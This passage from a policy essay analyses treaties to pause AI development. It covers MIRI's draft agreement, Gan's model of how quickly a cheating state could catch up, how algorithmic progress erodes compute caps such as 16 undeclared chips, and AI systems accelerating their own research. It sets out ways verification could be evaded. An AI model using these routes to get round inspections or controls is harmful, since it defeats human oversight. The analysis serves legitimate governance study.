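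In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams cannot make safety promises that the others can check. A monitoring agreement is meant to make such promises possible, and the researchers suggest agreements as a way out of the race. The model is still a reason to share evidence about safety, backed by a hold on deployment, before sharing detailed comparisons of who is ahead.

### How much time a halt would gain

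The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". MIRI based both estimates on a comparison of countries' models that it took from the testing company Artificial Analysis in October 2025. The estimates cover the time others would need to reach the existing frontier. MIRI says it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence.

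The six-month figure may still be about right. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a lead of four to eight months, taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. That estimate is a judgement made for a worked example, so it only weakly supports the six-month figure.

A halt might gain more time than the lead suggests, because followers learn from leaders and would have less left to learn as the gap closed. The AI Futures Project expects a Chinese developer to need about 12 months to catch up with an American one that had stopped. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would take that long if it owed about 80% of its progress to knowledge spreading from the leader. If it relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress actually comes from the leader.

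A delay of a couple of years looks less certain because Barnett reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and developers there can start from open-weight models without repeating the original training.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a much longer delay, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its Plan A includes inspections of data centres and a five-year pause from 2035. One of its authors told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The group presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a forecast, so the scenario sets a ten-year delay as a goal but doesn't provide evidence that inspections would achieve it.

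### Why a long pause is harder to keep

Gan tested what an agreement like Plan A would need. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the trailing country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it cheated after a year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap between the two countries' declared systems had not changed. Inspectors would have to find the violation, and the other government would have to respond, within that time.

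Gan then gives each outcome an invented value. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If inspectors expose the cheating in time, the other side resumes development and both countries end up in the race. If the probability of exposure is *p*, cheating is worth an average of 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), which is less than 2.5 once *p* exceeds about 32%.

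As the window shrinks, monitoring must be more intensive to reach 32%. With Gan's figures, the cost of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits after 18.9 months. Halving that cost would extend this period to 31.8 months, while a two-month delay in responding would shorten it to 10.9 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would be worthwhile at the original cost.

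These dates depend on the invented values, but the model also shows a weakness in punishing violations with a restart. Monitoring barely good enough to deter a calculating government would still miss 68% of violations by one that cheated anyway. When it did catch a violation, the restart would end the pause. The threat to restart may also not be believable. When Gan assumes that a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart during the first six months. A hold on a single agent avoids this problem, because a regulator can fine the developer or withdraw its licence without letting anyone else go ahead.

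### How a fixed limit loses its force

Better training methods would weaken the MIRI draft's limits even if everyone obeyed them. At the threefold yearly improvement the draft cites, training a model of a given capability would take one twenty-seventh as much compute after three years. A training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

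The same improvement would undermine the limit of 16 undeclared chips. After three years, a training run that takes 16 H100s about 1,460 days today would take about 54 days (1,460 ÷ 27). The run would still need approval because it would use more than 10²² FLOP, but no inspector would be monitoring those chips.

The threefold rate comes from research by Anson Ho and colleagues on models released between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance of the true rate being between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports rates of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from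 2023 to 2025 and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) imply only about 2.2-fold, by Epoch AI's calculation.

| Yearly improvement | Source | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ run in three years | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 132 days |
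| 3 times | MIRI draft | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 54 days |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7 days |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²⁷ | 35 hours |
| 20 times | MIRI | 8 × 10²⁷ | 4 hours |

The last rows are probably too pessimistic about small clusters. In the experiments behind the lowest estimate, replacing an older type of model with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in small training runs and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times larger. The savings that developers achieve in huge data centres may therefore be smaller on 16 chips.

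Some of the measured improvement also comes from training small models on the output of larger ones. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability for 3% of the computing. This method works well for catching up with existing models but may be much less useful for going beyond them. An agreement to prevent superintelligence could therefore allow some catching up, but an agreement about agents would have to be stricter, because a copy of a dangerous agent is also dangerous, however little computing it took to make.

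Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because companies rarely publish how much computing they used and benchmarks soon become too easy. Countries in an agreement could deal with this uncertainty by reviewing its limits every few months. But if they lowered the limits, inspectors would have to cover more and smaller sites, and eventually ordinary computers.

### Limits on research

To avoid that, MIRI's team wants to slow the improvement itself. It worries about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Researchers might also find an approach that needs few chips, which would make a limit on computing much less useful. Barnett thinks governments would need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

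Verifying these limits would require monitoring researchers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden work, so inspectors could interview many of them, and rivals might notice if leading experts disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and governments may refuse to open classified projects to inspectors.

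AI systems that do research would be harder to control because the MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with no extra chips or human researchers. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of accumulated research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the acceleration. Development kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The simulations leave out the chips needed for experiments and training, which a treaty would restrict, so they may exaggerate the danger under an agreement. Still, the results suggest that a treaty should restrict the use of existing models for AI research.

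Plan A relies on research transparency. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because transparency would help people learn which work is dangerous and stop it. But publishing everything would also help followers catch up. In Gan's model, halving the spread of knowledge lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Showing the work only to inspectors would avoid much of this problem.

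### Objections to delay

Critics can reasonably object that honest countries would stop while secret projects continued. MIRI replies that intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could expose such projects, and that few people have the expertise to run them. This is fairly convincing for a project that needs thousands of chips and well-known researchers, but much less so for military data centres that inspectors cannot enter. MIRI admits that leaders might one day have to choose between accepting the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement so that they can race.

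States that stay out of an agreement would gain an advantage even without hiding anything. The MIRI draft would deny them chips and manufacturing equipment, reward states that join, and allow sanctions or sabotage if necessary. It assumes that the United States and China could bring in or restrain nearly every other country. Barnett thinks this would be harder if more countries developed advanced AI or stopped following either power.

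Rules in only one country could make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, a cap on monthly risk that applies only to the leader raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the cap slows the leader at the most capable and dangerous stage and lets the follower catch up. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with continued safety research, lowers the risk to 29%. The timing and form of a national delay may therefore matter more than its length.

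The power to inspect data centres and question researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. MIRI argues that the present course is worse, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. It proposes narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. This comparison persuades only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Surveillance of researchers would be hard to justify for ordinary agents like Quay, and checks on the agent and its users would be less intrusive.

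Delay would also postpone benefits such as new medicines. The MIRI draft would preserve some of these benefits through its exemptions and by letting people keep using existing models. According to Semafor, supporters of faster development dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

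The benefit of waiting depends on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if it can, and from 99% to 79% if it can't. These figures assume the technology is very dangerous, so someone who thought the risk was 1% would see much less to gain from waiting.

Barnett argues against waiting for clearer evidence and pausing later, because some changes, such as the discovery of better methods or the release of a dangerous model, are almost impossible to reverse. Political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspectors, are easier to reverse. Since nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, Barnett recommends tracking chips and requiring reports now, without halting anything. This is a strong argument for early monitoring but a weaker one for an early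 halt.

Negotiations could set off a rush to act before the rules took effect. Barnett expects that states might stockpile chips before a ban, and the MIRI draft could lead developers to hurry too, because it lets people keep running models trained before the agreement. Companies could also release agents to customers before testing became compulsory. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to rush by applying the rules to any system trained or deployed after talks began. That would work for an agent like Quay, which its developer could withdraw, but an open-weight agent released during the talks would remain available.
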